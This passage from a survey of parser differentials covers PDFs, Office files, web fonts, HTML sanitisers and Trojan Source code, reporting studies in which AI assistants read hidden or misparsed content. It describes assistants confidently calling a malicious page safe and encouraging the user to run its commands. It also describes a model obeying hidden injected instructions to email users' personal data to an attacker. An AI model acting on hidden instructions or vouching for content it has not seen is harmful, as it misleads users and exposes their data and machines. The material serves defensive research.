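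These comparisons are good evidence about which text reaches a model, but weaker evidence that the choice of model makes no difference afterwards, because several services also supply an image of the page. Anthropic's API guide and OpenAI's *File inputs* both describe sending the model an image of each page with its extracted text. Google's *Document understanding* describes giving Gemini 3 models the text embedded in a PDF alongside visual processing of its pages. If the services worked this way in March 2026, many of the models had a picture of the correct page and still answered from the false text. Results from the three Claude models suggest that greater capability did not help them notice the conflict.

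The wording of the tests may have contributed. The question tests told the model to return the exact short answer "and nothing else", which left it no room to report that the text and the image disagreed. A small experiment with a more open request had a different result. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an algebra quiz and asked for a complete answer sheet. The visible page had five problems and an optional challenge, but one version of the PDF also had a sixth problem, in its text layer only. Both assistants solved the sixth problem and noted that it was missing from the visible page. They did not obey the other hidden instructions in the file, and they kept the visible order of two questions that the text layer reversed.

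Howard ran each condition only once per assistant and had no control over how the assistants processed the PDF. Still, the answer sheets show that a model can detect a mismatch, report it, and do the hidden work anyway. A teacher who reads the note just gets an unnecessary answer, but software that takes only the answers from the sheet would lose the warning.

### Gemini's web chat and the 120-page document

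Gemini's web chat gave no false answers in any of the 25 one-page tests. Its behaviour fitted a product that draws the page and gives the model an image, without the extracted text. Liu and Ming then lengthened the documents with harmless pages and kept the test page at the end:

| Length of the document | Override (of 3) | Hidden text (of 11) | Reading order (of 3) | Font decoding (of 8) | Total (of 25) |
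|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 pages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 pages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 pages | 3 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

The change happened somewhere between 81 and 120 pages. The test page was the last page in every version, so its position cannot explain the difference. The long documents also did worse than one-page documents sent through Gemini's API, which had exposed 12 gaps. Gemini's chat did not notify the user that it was processing the file differently, and a trial with a short file would not have revealed the change.

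Liu and Ming suggest that Google made the switch to save money, because drawing every page and processing the images costs more as a document gets longer. They inferred this from changes in the output and could not see Google's system or its reasons. Anthropic's figures make the explanation plausible. It estimates that a three-page PDF on Bedrock uses about 1,000 tokens, the units in which language models process text, when the model receives only text, and about 7,000 when it also receives images. But a 120-page document would not necessarily exceed the model's limits. Google's API counts each PDF page as 258 tokens, or about 31,000 for 120 pages, and accepts up to 1,000 pages. The chat product may have had a lower token limit, or it may have sent long files to a search tool that works on text.

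Claude's chat product has a similar page limit. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Liu and Ming did not test Claude on longer files. The effect would probably differ from Gemini's, since Claude's web chat had already exposed 19 gaps on single pages. Extracted text evidently reaches the model whatever the PDF's length, but above 100 pages the model doesn't receive the images that might have contradicted that text.

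### Longer documents and company responses

Apart from the Gemini length test, the study's service tests all used one-page documents. A false passage could be less effective in a longer file, because many companies split documents into short chunks and retrieve only those that seem relevant to a question. The passage might never reach the model, or might arrive cut in half. In a separate check, Liu and Ming placed 14 of the gaps in an existing PDF without changing the appearance of its first page. For each gap, at least one of the six text-only programs returned the marker. This shows that the mechanisms do not depend on specially simple files, but the researchers did not test whether these markers would be retrieved or appear in a model's answer.

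The researchers reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper, and say they are still coordinating with them. None of the companies appears to have replied publicly. The API results therefore only describe the services as they were in March 2026, and the GPT-5.5 comparison gives reason to expect that some have since changed. A company can replace its extraction software without renaming the model, so users can't tell from a version number whether an old result still holds.

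Converting files to another format would not avoid the problem. In November 2026, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* reported similar differences between the displayed and extracted content of Office documents.

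## Word, Excel and PowerPoint files: stored content against displayed content

An Office file stores its content separately from the rules for displaying it. A program can therefore copy the content correctly and still return something different from what Word, Excel or PowerPoint shows. Two 2026 studies measured how this affects language models. Penghui Li of Nanyang Technological University tested text extractors and eight AI products in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*. Liu, Liu and colleagues extended the split-view PDF research to Office files in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*.

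### A ZIP archive of linked parts

Since 2007, Office has by default used .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files, which follow the Office Open XML standard. The standard, published by Ecma International (2008), describes each file as a package of separate parts. The package is normally a ZIP archive, and most of its parts are XML. A spreadsheet has one part for each sheet, others for shared text and styles, and small files that record how the parts connect. A Word document keeps its main text in one part and its headers, footers, footnotes and comments in others.

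Word, Excel and PowerPoint combine these parts whenever someone opens the file, following a standard of more than 5,000 pages. Text extractors implement only some of that standard. ZIP readers can also read different contents from the same archive, but both studies avoided that problem by using valid files that Office opened normally.

### What to read, how to interpret it and in what order

An extractor's developer must decide which parts to read, how to interpret their values, and in what order to output the result.

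One of Li's test files is a pump manual with the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. A reader sees the footer on the page, but an extractor that reads only the main text misses the limit. A summary of the extracted text can be correct in every sentence and still give no sign that the limit is missing. An extractor can also include text that doesn't appear on the page, such as text marked as hidden or an image description for blind users.

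Li's main example of interpretation is a budget spreadsheet in which the cell for the total stores 1,000,000 but Excel displays $1,000 because of the cell's number format. Microsoft's *Number format codes in Excel for Mac* explains that a comma in the format can scale a number down by a thousand, so that 12000 appears as 12. Li ran seven extractors on such a cell, and six of them (markitdown, openpyxl, pandas, unstructured, calamine and Docling) returned 1,000,000.

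The exception was Apache Tika, which relies on the Apache POI library. POI's *Class DataFormatter* describes a component for programs that need to show data "exactly as it appears in Excel". But Tika does not reproduce every format. When Liu and colleagues tried a format that displays a fixed text whatever number the cell holds, Tika returned the stored number, as did the other seven spreadsheet tools they tested.

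The stored value is sometimes the correct one. Accountants use scaling formats to show figures in thousands, usually under a heading such as "in thousands", and a stored 1,000,000 then appears as $1,000. A model that receives both the heading and the stored value could report a billion dollars. If the heading is missing, a manager could approve what looks like $1,000 while the model reports a million.

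Formulas cause a similar problem, because a cell stores both the formula and the result from the last calculation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the saved result was 92,874, but Excel recalculated the formula when it opened the file and showed 57,299. All eight of their spreadsheet tools returned saved results.

A PowerPoint file stores the positions of a slide's text boxes but not the order in which people should read them. Microsoft warns that screen readers read a slide's elements in the order the author added them, which may be very different from their order on the screen. A slide with a sensible layout can therefore be confusing to follow with a screen reader. Authors can change the reading order, but Microsoft's *Make slides easier to read by using the Reading Order pane* notes that this may change how overlapping objects look.

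Li placed four boxes on a slide in two rows, A and B above C and D, and gave it to five extractors:

| Extractor | Order returned | Apparent rule |
|---|---|---|
| python-pptx, Apache Tika | C, A, D, B | The order in the file |
| markitdown, unstructured | B, A, D, C | The exact height of each box on the slide |
| Docling | A, B, C, D | Row by row, as a person would read |

The second rule fails because B and D are slightly higher than their neighbours, a difference a person would ignore. In a contract, such a difference can reverse an obligation. Li made a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning the contractor covers the client's losses. Extractors that followed either of the first two rules returned "Client indemnifies Contractor", which uses the same words and is just as fluent.

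The problem is smaller in Word files. During editing, Word often splits a single word into several pieces, which an extractor has to join. All six Word extractors in Li's tests did this. But if one piece is hidden, joining can change the meaning. For example, if "un" is hidden, the page shows "authorized" while the extracted text has "unauthorized".

### What ten extractors added and left out

Most extractors' documentation doesn't list everything they read, and searching their source code can miss most of it. An ordinary code search of python-pptx found two kinds of XML element, because the library declares their names separately from the code that uses them. Li wrote an analysis that followed those declarations and found 179. Li then put canaries in channels, the places that can hold text, and checked which canaries appeared in the output of ten widely used extractors.

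For 31 channels, at least one extractor disagreed with the normal Office display:

| Format | Channels with unseen content that an extractor returned | Channels with visible content that an extractor dropped |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

Every extractor failed on at least one channel. Whether content counts as unseen depends on which view of the file a person uses. Li counted speaker notes as unseen because they don't appear in a slide show. Liu and colleagues excluded them because a presenter may well read them, and also excluded white text on a white background, which Office does draw. They used a language model to search the standard and collected 639 candidate features. After they tested these and removed duplicates, 21 mechanisms remained, with twelve in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint.

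An extractor that reads more of a file recovers more visible text but usually returns more hidden text too. In Li's Word tests, python-docx returned one hidden channel and dropped six visible ones, while Tika returned three hidden channels and dropped one visible one. Liu and colleagues counted only unwanted content, so python-docx looked safe in their study and Tika looked poor. python-docx returned content from one of the eight Word mechanisms, and Tika from 16 of all 21 mechanisms. A company choosing an extractor from those figures alone would not see that python-docx drops visible text, including footers.

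Changing the extractor makes less difference for spreadsheets, which store most hidden cells alongside visible ones. All eight spreadsheet tools returned the unwanted content for five of the twelve Excel mechanisms.

The text a program extracts also depends on its version and settings. Liu and colleagues found that version 3.8.3 of pandoc, a document converter, left out a text box beyond the edge of the page, while version 3.10 included it. A routine update could therefore add text to a model's input that no reader of the document has seen.

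### How common these features are

To find out how often ordinary files contain such features, Li examined 2,229 Office files from a collection of government documents and from national open-data sites:

| File type | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint (312 files) | Speaker notes | 71% |
| | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| | Hidden slide | 1% |
| Word (1,000 files) | Footer | 56% |
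| | Header | 24% |
| | Footnote | 13% |
| | Text box | 12% |
| | Hidden text | 7% |
| Excel (917 files) | Number format that changes the value | 7% |
| | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| | Hidden row | 5% |
| | Cell comment | 5% |

A filter that rejected every file with any of these features would reject most presentations and most Word documents. Liu and colleagues found lower rates in other collections, with 16 of their 21 mechanisms appearing in fewer than 2% of files. Hidden sheets were among those 16, though Li found them in 6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rare features could usefully trigger a closer look, but the common ones could not. Because rates vary so much between collections, a company would have to measure its own files before deciding which features are rare.

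Hidden spreadsheet content has caused serious mistakes even with no attacker or language model involved. In 2008, lawyers for Barclays converted a spreadsheet of Lehman Brothers contracts to PDF. According to ABA Journal's *Excel Error by a Cleary Gottlieb Associate Alters Lehman Asset Deal*, a junior lawyer resized the rows, which made hidden rows reappear and mistakenly added 179 contracts to the agreement to buy Lehman's assets. The lawyers noticed about two weeks later and had to ask the bankruptcy court to exclude those contracts.

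In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) responded to a freedom of information request by publishing a spreadsheet with a hidden tab that listed the surname, initials, rank and role of all 9,483 officers and staff. *PSNI facing a £750k fine following spreadsheet error* (2024), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes people who moved house or cut themselves off from relatives because they feared for their lives. The PSNI's *What price privacy* confirms that the regulator later fined the service £750,000.

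### Eight products and 400 trials

Services that send a model both the text and the page images of a PDF often send only the text of an Office file. OpenAI documents this difference for Word and PowerPoint files in its API, and Anthropic tells users that Claude extracts only text from documents other than PDFs. Spreadsheets can lose more, because OpenAI's API takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. A total in row 1,200 might not reach the model that answers the question.

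In October 2026, Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents, which can run programs on a user's files. The test had five scenarios: a hidden false claim about a security certificate, the pump manual's footer, the number format, the reordered contract clause and the hidden prefix in "unauthorized". None of the files contained instructions to the model. Li ran each scenario ten times on each product, for a total of 400 trials, and counted an attack as successful if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

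| Product | Hidden claim | Omitted footer | Number format | Slide order | Hidden prefix | Misled overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (chat) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Claude (chat) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (chat) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| ChatGPT (chat) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 86% |
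| Codex (agent) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Code (agent) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Antigravity (agent) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

The files misled the products in 64% of all trials and the chat assistants in 75%. The number format worked best, succeeding at least nine times out of ten on seven of the eight products.

Chat assistants and coding agents from the same company gave very different results. The files misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. They misled Google's Gemini in 100% and its Antigravity in 22%. Coding agents are not generally safer, however, because OpenAI's Codex was misled in 82% of trials and ChatGPT in only 40%. The comparison is also imperfect because Li asked the chat assistants only to summarise the file, but gave the agents specific tasks, such as finding the total due on an invoice.

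The four agents had the same prompts, but their tool calls showed that they read the files differently. Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on standard extraction tools. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the ZIP archive and looked at its parts. The archive still contains information that extraction discards, such as the mark that hides text, the number format of a cell and the position of a box. Antigravity could therefore report that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. But unpacking helps only if the agent also looks in the right place. Claude Code repeated the stored total in all ten trials, and Antigravity missed the footer in all ten.

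Li had to test the chat products by hand in a browser and so used few documents per scenario, which means ten successes might reflect one unusual file. The larger test by Liu and colleagues makes that less likely. They put each of their 21 mechanisms into ten documents based on financial reports and tried all 210 documents on seven chat products. For every combination of product and mechanism, either all ten documents produced the false answer or none did. Through four companies' APIs, the false content appeared in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service. It never appeared in 840 trials with matching documents that lacked it.

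Every test file contained a trap, so these percentages don't estimate how often a user will get a wrong answer from an ordinary document.

### The same extracted text in three models

A model might misread a correct number, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that extraction caused the error. Li therefore bypassed the products' own file handling and gave three models the extracted text directly, with a neutral question such as "What is the total amount due on this invoice?" The prompts in the two conditions differed only in the extracted text, which came from either markitdown's reading of the misleading file or a clean file with the same visible content.

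GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 gave the false answer in all ten trials of every scenario with the misleading text, and the right answer in all ten with the clean text. Only the extracted text changed, so the misleading text must have caused the false answers. Li left out the slide scenario because different extractors return the boxes in different orders. None of the models flagged the total of 1,000,000 as doubtful. Claude Opus 5.5 checked it against the individual items, but the extractor had returned those unscaled too, so they added up to the same total.

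Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a finished product, Claude's chat application. Three Claude models of different capability read Office files through the same document software, and all three gave false answers for the same 16 of the 21 mechanisms.

The choice of model can still matter when the model controls how the file is read. Li tested Notion, a document application in which users can pick a model. All five scenarios misled Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every trial, but none misled Grok-4.6-xhigh. All three models started with extracted text, but Grok also had the document rendered as an image and examined it. Li concludes that whether a scenario succeeds depends on the ingestion path rather than the model, but in Notion the model determined part of that path.

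### Prism: rebuilding what a person sees

Li's defence, Prism, reconstructs the text that a person would see and gives the model only that text. It relies on the Office standard, which specifies how most content is displayed. Prism collects the text and values from the relevant parts, removes what the normal view hides, applies the number formats, and orders and joins what remains. For the test files, it returns 1,000 for the budget total, restores the 80 psi limit and drops the hidden "un".

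The standard doesn't specify where everything appears on the page. Suppose a paragraph reads "the contract is valid" and a separate floating text box contains "not". Whether a person reads "the contract is not valid" depends on where the software draws the box. In such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and uses a vision model to read both images. If the results agree, it accepts the order they show. Otherwise, it reports the passage as ambiguous.

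Prism doesn't use these images to determine values or hidden text, because renderers also make mistakes. One of the two programs misreads the number format in the budget example. Neither program is Microsoft Office, so both could also show the same layout and still differ from what an Office user would see.

Applying the rules takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown and about 12 seconds for rendering. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contain floating elements that may need rendering. If only those files were rendered, Word documents would take about 2.5 seconds on average, and a company that processes many presentations would get little benefit from the faster method.

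Prism corrected all five scenarios. Li then made 28 more misleading documents with different values, wording and hiding places. The three models gave false answers in all 84 trials with ordinary extracted text and in none of the 84 with Prism's text. Li also tested Prism on 26 slide layouts, and it recovered the reading order in all 14 that had one clear order. These results are limited because the same researcher designed the attacks and the defence, and the 28 documents used the same four mechanisms as the originals.

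Prism can also check an existing extractor instead of replacing it, which suits coding agents that choose their own tools. In this mode, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%, though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. Some of the five contained real differences, such as text outside the visible slide, so a user might want the warning. Li kept the rate down partly by allowing whole lines to change places, since many harmless slides store their text out of order. The check can therefore miss a reordered clause if each of its boxes forms a separate line.

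The fast method does not yet cover PowerPoint content, or chart text and printed headers in Excel. Prism also excludes encrypted files and the older .doc, .xls and .ppt formats. Li did not establish whether the rendering step catches text that is technically visible but too small to notice. An attacker could also use visible text to try to influence the vision model that reads the images.

Some users, such as a presenter who asks for a summary of the speaker notes, want the content that Prism removes. Liu and colleagues suggest that extractors record where each piece of text came from and its role in the document. A model could then distinguish a footnote from a hidden row, or a displayed total from a stored one. They have not built such an extractor, and most extractors currently return all the text as plain text.

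## Web pages: a custom font that misled AI assistants

A web page, like an Office file, keeps its text separate from the rules for displaying it. The text is in HTML, a markup language that labels each part of the page, such as a heading, link or paragraph. A browser parses the HTML into a tree called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Style rules, written in CSS, set each part's size, colour, position and font. The website can supply the font for the browser to download. The browser then looks up the glyph for each code point in the font and draws it.

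A website can supply a font that draws a different letter from the one in the HTML, as *PDF Mirage* did with fonts embedded in documents. The DOM still contains the original code points. An assistant that only fetches the HTML and extracts its text never loads the font, and may ignore the style rules that determine whether a passage is visible. On most pages this does no harm, because ordinary fonts draw an A for the code point of A.

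Some AI tools do look at the drawn page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to fingerprint AI agents that operate a browser, distinguishes between agents that read screenshots, agents that read the DOM and agents that read the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a compact description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. A raw DOM can be too long to give to a model. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML. The accessibility tree is shorter, but on badly built sites it can hide important controls or list them in a confusing order. Neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree records the shapes that a font draws, so of the three kinds, only agents that read screenshots would see remapped letters as a person does.

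### One page and eleven assistants

In March 2026 LayerX, a company that sells browser security, published a test of assistants that do not render pages. Its researchers made a page whose HTML contained fan fiction about the video game *BioShock* and a block of apparently random characters. The page's font displayed those characters as a readable message, which promised visitors a hidden extra if they typed certain commands into their computer. The commands would have given an attacker remote control of the machine. Style rules hid the story, so a person saw the message, while a text extractor returned the story and the apparently random characters.

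In December 2025 the researchers asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. None noticed the visible instructions, and all said the page posed no security concern. In many cases the assistant encouraged the user to follow the steps. More pointed questions designed to prompt a warning made no difference.

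The extracted text failed both of Liu and Ming's conditions, since it left out the message on the page and added a story that nobody could see. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) compares the page to a book with a second message in ink that only humans can see, and adds that humans see both messages. The gap on LayerX's page was wider, because the person and the assistant could not read any of the same sentences. The page targeted the person and contained no instructions to the model, so it was not a prompt injection. The assistant's reassurance made the message more persuasive.

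LayerX's announcement that a font can compromise "every AI system in the market" goes well beyond this evidence. The company tested one page, and only on assistants that parse HTML without rendering it. It did not report how many times it repeated each question, or whether the assistants would have objected to the same commands in plain text. Without that comparison, readers can't easily tell how much of the failure came from the font. The mechanism is clear, because an assistant that never loads a font can't determine what its letters look like. An assistant could still have reported that it couldn't interpret part of the page, but web pages often contain encoded data, so programs have a reason to ignore such blocks.

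### Who is responsible for the gap

LayerX reported the problem to seven companies in mid-December 2025 and later published their responses:

| Company | Response | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and opened a case | None published |
| Google | Accepted it as high priority, then closed it on 27 January 2026 | It relied too heavily on social engineering, and Google found no scenario with significant harm to users |
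| Anthropic | Closed it the same day | Its policy excludes social engineering and problems with the content of responses |
| OpenAI | Closed it the next day | It lacked the required impact |
| Perplexity | Closed it after three days | This was a known limitation of language models, and the user had to run the commands |
| Dia | Closed it after two days | Its programme covers prompt injection only if it automatically leaks data or takes unauthorised actions |
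| xAI | Closed it the next day | Its programme excludes problems with models, which have a separate contact address |

Social engineering means persuading people to do something that harms them. LayerX says that only Microsoft fully addressed the issue, but does not describe the fix. No other company appears to have announced a fix since, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test. SC Media's *Novel font-rendering attack prevents AI assistants from detecting illicit code* and Malwarebytes both repeat LayerX's findings without adding their own tests.

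The companies that declined have a reasonable case. Vulnerability reporting programmes mainly cover faults that let an attacker get past a technical barrier, for example to read someone's data or run code without permission. LayerX's page could do neither until the user opened a command window and typed the commands, which a user could do without consulting an assistant. A company can also decline a report without denying the problem. Perplexity acknowledged the limitation, and xAI directed LayerX to another address.

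But some of their reasons fit the page badly. Perplexity compared the situation to following bad advice on any website, but this user doubted the advice and asked for a second opinion. Perplexity also said an AI system had suggested the commands, when they came from the page. Dia applied a rule about prompt injection to a page that contained no prompt injection.

The scope of a reporting programme matters less to users than an assistant's confidence about a page it has not rendered. LayerX recommends that assistants render pages, compare the visible text with the DOM and inspect unusual fonts, all of which takes extra computation. If an assistant cannot do this, LayerX recommends that it avoid strong claims such as "The page is safe". With very little extra computation, the assistant could instead say that it had read only the page's underlying text, which would be accurate whether or not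 the font was misleading.

Malwarebytes advises users to copy the exact command into the assistant instead of relying on its reading of the page. On a page with a remapped font, copying picks up the underlying characters, so the pasted text would not match what the user sees, which is a useful warning. To have the assistant check the visible command, the user would have to retype it or supply a screenshot.

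### Instructions that only the model receives

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, May 2025) had already used web fonts in the opposite direction. Its web pages and PDFs showed people harmless text while the model received instructions, combining a parser differential with a prompt injection. The study was independent of LayerX and came from researchers at the University of South Florida, where *PDF Mirage* originated, and two other universities.

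In the first experiment, the hidden instructions tried to make GPT-4o repeat a company's slogan or express a political view:

| Hidden content | Success in web pages | Success in PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 47% | 70% |
| Political view | 20% | 63% |

The researchers suggest that complex HTML markup interfered with the instructions, but they did not test this explanation. They also tried the attack on five other models. GPT-4.1 was the most susceptible of the six, with success rates of 77% and 80%, and they infer that more capable models may be more vulnerable. Six models from two companies are weak evidence for this inference, and Liu and Ming later found that three Claude models of different capability were equally exposed.

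The second experiment involved private data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had permission to send email from a user's account, and the earlier conversation contained personal details. A document then told the model, in text the user could not see, to email those details to an attacker. Each rate comes from 60 tests:

| Data | Direct instruction | Direct instruction after a genuine email request | Disguised instruction |
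|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| Age | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| Phone number | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| Location | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| US Social Security number | 0% | Model generally refused | 20% |
| Credit card number | 0% | Model generally refused | 30% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the wording of the instruction was decisive. But in their regression, which estimates each factor's separate effect, only the sensitivity of the data had a clear effect (p = 0.0001), while the wording did not (p = 0.755). The regression result for wording is hard to reconcile with the table, in which disguising the instruction raised the successes for names from 30 to 55 out of 60. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

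The published version of the study adds a test that helps to separate the effect of the font from the model's willingness to obey. Ten volunteers each reviewed 20 files with ordinary, visible injections and 20 with injections hidden by a font. GPT-4o then processed the files that the volunteers had not flagged:

| Type of injection | Files reviewed | Flagged by volunteers | Blocked by GPT-4o | Successful |
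|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 200 | 144 | 11 of the remaining 56 | 45 (22.5%) |
| Hidden by a font | 200 | 0 | 42 of 200 | 158 (79%) |

GPT-4o blocked about a fifth of the instructions it received in both groups, so the font did not noticeably change how the model treated them. Nearly all of the font's advantage came from getting the instructions past the volunteers, who could not have done better by reading more carefully because the instructions were not on the displayed page.

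### Fonts that publishers use against scrapers

Some website owners deliberately remap fonts to keep their writing out of AI training data. ShieldFont is a free web font made by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, according to TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026). It shows readers the author's words while the HTML contains different ones. In the sample essay on ShieldFont's *Live demo*, the underlying text includes the phrase "why I beefed microwaving that".

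The font works the same way for a company collecting training data and a reader who wants an assistant to summarise the essay, so both get the decoy. According to the demo page, people who use a screen reader, a translator or their own font also need to uncover the text before reading it, which requires JavaScript. A security tool that treated every remapped font as an attack would flag these pages too.

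Other tools with the same aim change the text itself. RMIT, an Australian university, promotes one called Sans AI. In *Sans AI*, MacWright (2026) found that the tool's options for social media and web pages alter the characters instead of using a font.

### When a sanitiser and a browser parse HTML differently

With a remapped font, the browser and the assistant can work from the same DOM and differ only in how they use it. An older problem occurs earlier, during parsing, when two programs build different trees from the same HTML. Suppose a website allows formatting in users' comments. It has to prevent cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone adds code that runs in other visitors' browsers. A sanitiser on the server parses each comment, removes unsafe markup and writes the rest out as HTML, which the visitor's browser parses again. If the sanitiser parses a passage as plain text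 and the browser parses it as markup, code in that passage can get past the sanitiser and run.

HTML makes such disagreements likely because browsers repair faulty pages rather than reject them, sometimes moving elements to another part of the tree. The meaning of markup also depends on its surroundings, especially inside embedded drawings and mathematical formulas, which follow different rules. A sanitiser on a server runs without information about which browser the visitor has or exactly where on the page the comment will go.

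To measure the problem, Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, generated 12 million HTML fragments that were difficult to parse. They ran the fragments through 11 sanitisers in five programming languages, then opened the results in three browser engines. All 11 sanitisers made parsing errors, and nine let code through, six in their default settings and three only in more permissive ones. Without any sanitising, 855,290 fragments ran code. Another 19,843 were harmless until a sanitiser rewrote them. The fragments were designed to cause trouble, so these counts don't indicate how often ordinary comments are dangerous.

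A parser closer to the browser's was not necessarily safer. Klein and Johns scored how closely each sanitiser's tree matched the browser's, from 0 to 1. The most accurate sanitiser, rgrove/sanitize, scored 0.94 in most comparisons but still let code through in permissive settings. Loofah scored only about 0.22 and let none through. Loofah and sanitize-html, the other sanitiser that withstood the test, both encoded text when they wrote it out, so that a browser could not parse it as markup. This encoding made up for inaccurate parsing, though a sanitiser that parses HTML incorrectly can still damage harmless comments.

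Even a sanitiser that followed the HTML standard perfectly would not match every browser. Firefox handled some embedded content differently from Chromium, and one bypass that Klein and Johns found depended on that difference. Maintainers had fixed most of the reported bypasses by the time of publication, but two of the sanitisers had been abandoned. Klein and Johns recommend a strict policy limiting which scripts the browser may run, as a second defence. They also point to work on sanitisers built into browsers, which browser updates would keep current with changes to HTML.

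### How cloaking differs

In cloaking, a server sends different bytes to different visitors, such as an ordinary article to a search engine and an advertisement to a person. Every program may parse its copy correctly. Cloaking is not a parser differential, because that requires the same input. In both cases, though, the user may notice that an assistant's description of a page doesn't match the screen.

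An investigator can check whether the user and the assistant received the same page by saving the assistant's copy, along with its fonts and style rules, and opening it in the user's browser. If the browser displays what the user originally saw, the browser and the assistant interpreted the same page differently. If it displays what the assistant described, the server probably sent the user something else.

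Cloaking and the custom font also need different remedies. An assistant that takes the DOM from the user's browser avoids cloaking because it works from the page the user received, but it would still have missed LayerX's message. An assistant that fetches and renders its own copy could have read that message, but a cloaking server could still send it a different page.

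## Trojan Source and GlassWorm: code that reviewers and computers read differently

A human reviewer and a compiler can read different instructions from the same source file because some Unicode characters are invisible, and some of these change the order in which other characters appear on screen. Most of the differences found in PDFs and web pages cannot occur in source code, which is plain text with no embedded fonts or style rules.

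### Stored order and displayed order

Software stores text in the order in which people read it. English runs from left to right on the screen, while Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a line that mixes them has a different order in the file and on the screen. The line "Call שרה today" contains the Hebrew name Sarah, which has three letters, shin, resh and he:

| Order | Contents of the line |
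|---|---|
| Stored in the file | Call, shin, resh, he, today |
| On the screen, from left to right | Call, he, resh, shin, today |

A Hebrew reader starts at the right-hand end of the name, so the reader and the computer both read shin first. Software works out the displayed order using a set of rules called the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm. Letters have the direction of their script, while spaces and most punctuation take theirs from the surrounding text.

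The rules alone sometimes put text in the wrong order. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's guidance for programming tools, gives the example of an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both company names in Latin letters. When the line runs from right to left, YouTube is on the right, where an Arabic reader begins. If software lays out the same characters from left to right, Google is on the right, and the sentence seems to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

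A writer can prevent this with bidirectional control characters, which are invisible and change the direction in which software displays text. Some start a passage with its own direction, and others end the passage. The end of a line also closes any passage still open.

### Where a comment ends

Programmers explain their code to each other in comments, which the compiler ignores. Strings hold text that the program will handle as data, such as a message to the user. Punctuation marks show where each comment or string begins and ends.

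Compilers process these marks in stored order and generally ignore text direction. Most programming languages forbid control characters in the middle of an instruction but allow them in comments and strings, where people need to write in any language. Software that displays the code usually applies the bidirectional rules to the whole line, even if a comment ends partway through it. A control character inside a comment can therefore make part of the comment appear outside it, or code outside the comment appear inside it.

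In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson (2023) showed that an attacker could use this to write a file that looks like one working program but compiles as another. The two Cambridge researchers first published the work in November 2021. It grew out of their earlier study of hidden characters that mislead text-processing models, according to the announcement, also titled *Trojan Source*, on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

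*Trojan Source* includes a short C program as an example, which also appears on the project's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*. The program first records that the user is not an administrator. A reviewer then sees a comment, "begin admins only", followed by a check that lets only administrators continue and a command that prints "You are an admin." The reviewer would therefore expect the program to print nothing. But in the order the characters are stored, the check is inside the comment, so the compiler ignores it and the program prints the message for everyone. In a real system, the missing check could be one that protects a payment or a password.

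Working code can also be made to look like a comment. In a Python example, the word "return" appears to be part of a comment but is an instruction that ends the function before it deducts money from a customer's account. A third technique makes a string longer than it looks, so a comparison between two apparently identical words fails.

Boucher and Anderson made working examples in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Only Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, already had a defence, but its compiler rejected some kinds of bidirectional control character and accepted others. The examples also worked in a Chinese and an Israeli text encoding, so replacing Unicode would not solve the problem.

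Reviewers saw different things depending on their editor. The researchers tested thirteen code editors and code-sharing websites in October 2021. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code displayed the misleading version, while Notepad++ showed the control characters as symbols. Some editors coloured the comments oddly, which might have alerted a careful reviewer, but this varied with the editor and the example. The control characters also survived copying and pasting, so a programmer could bring them into a project with a snippet from a help forum.

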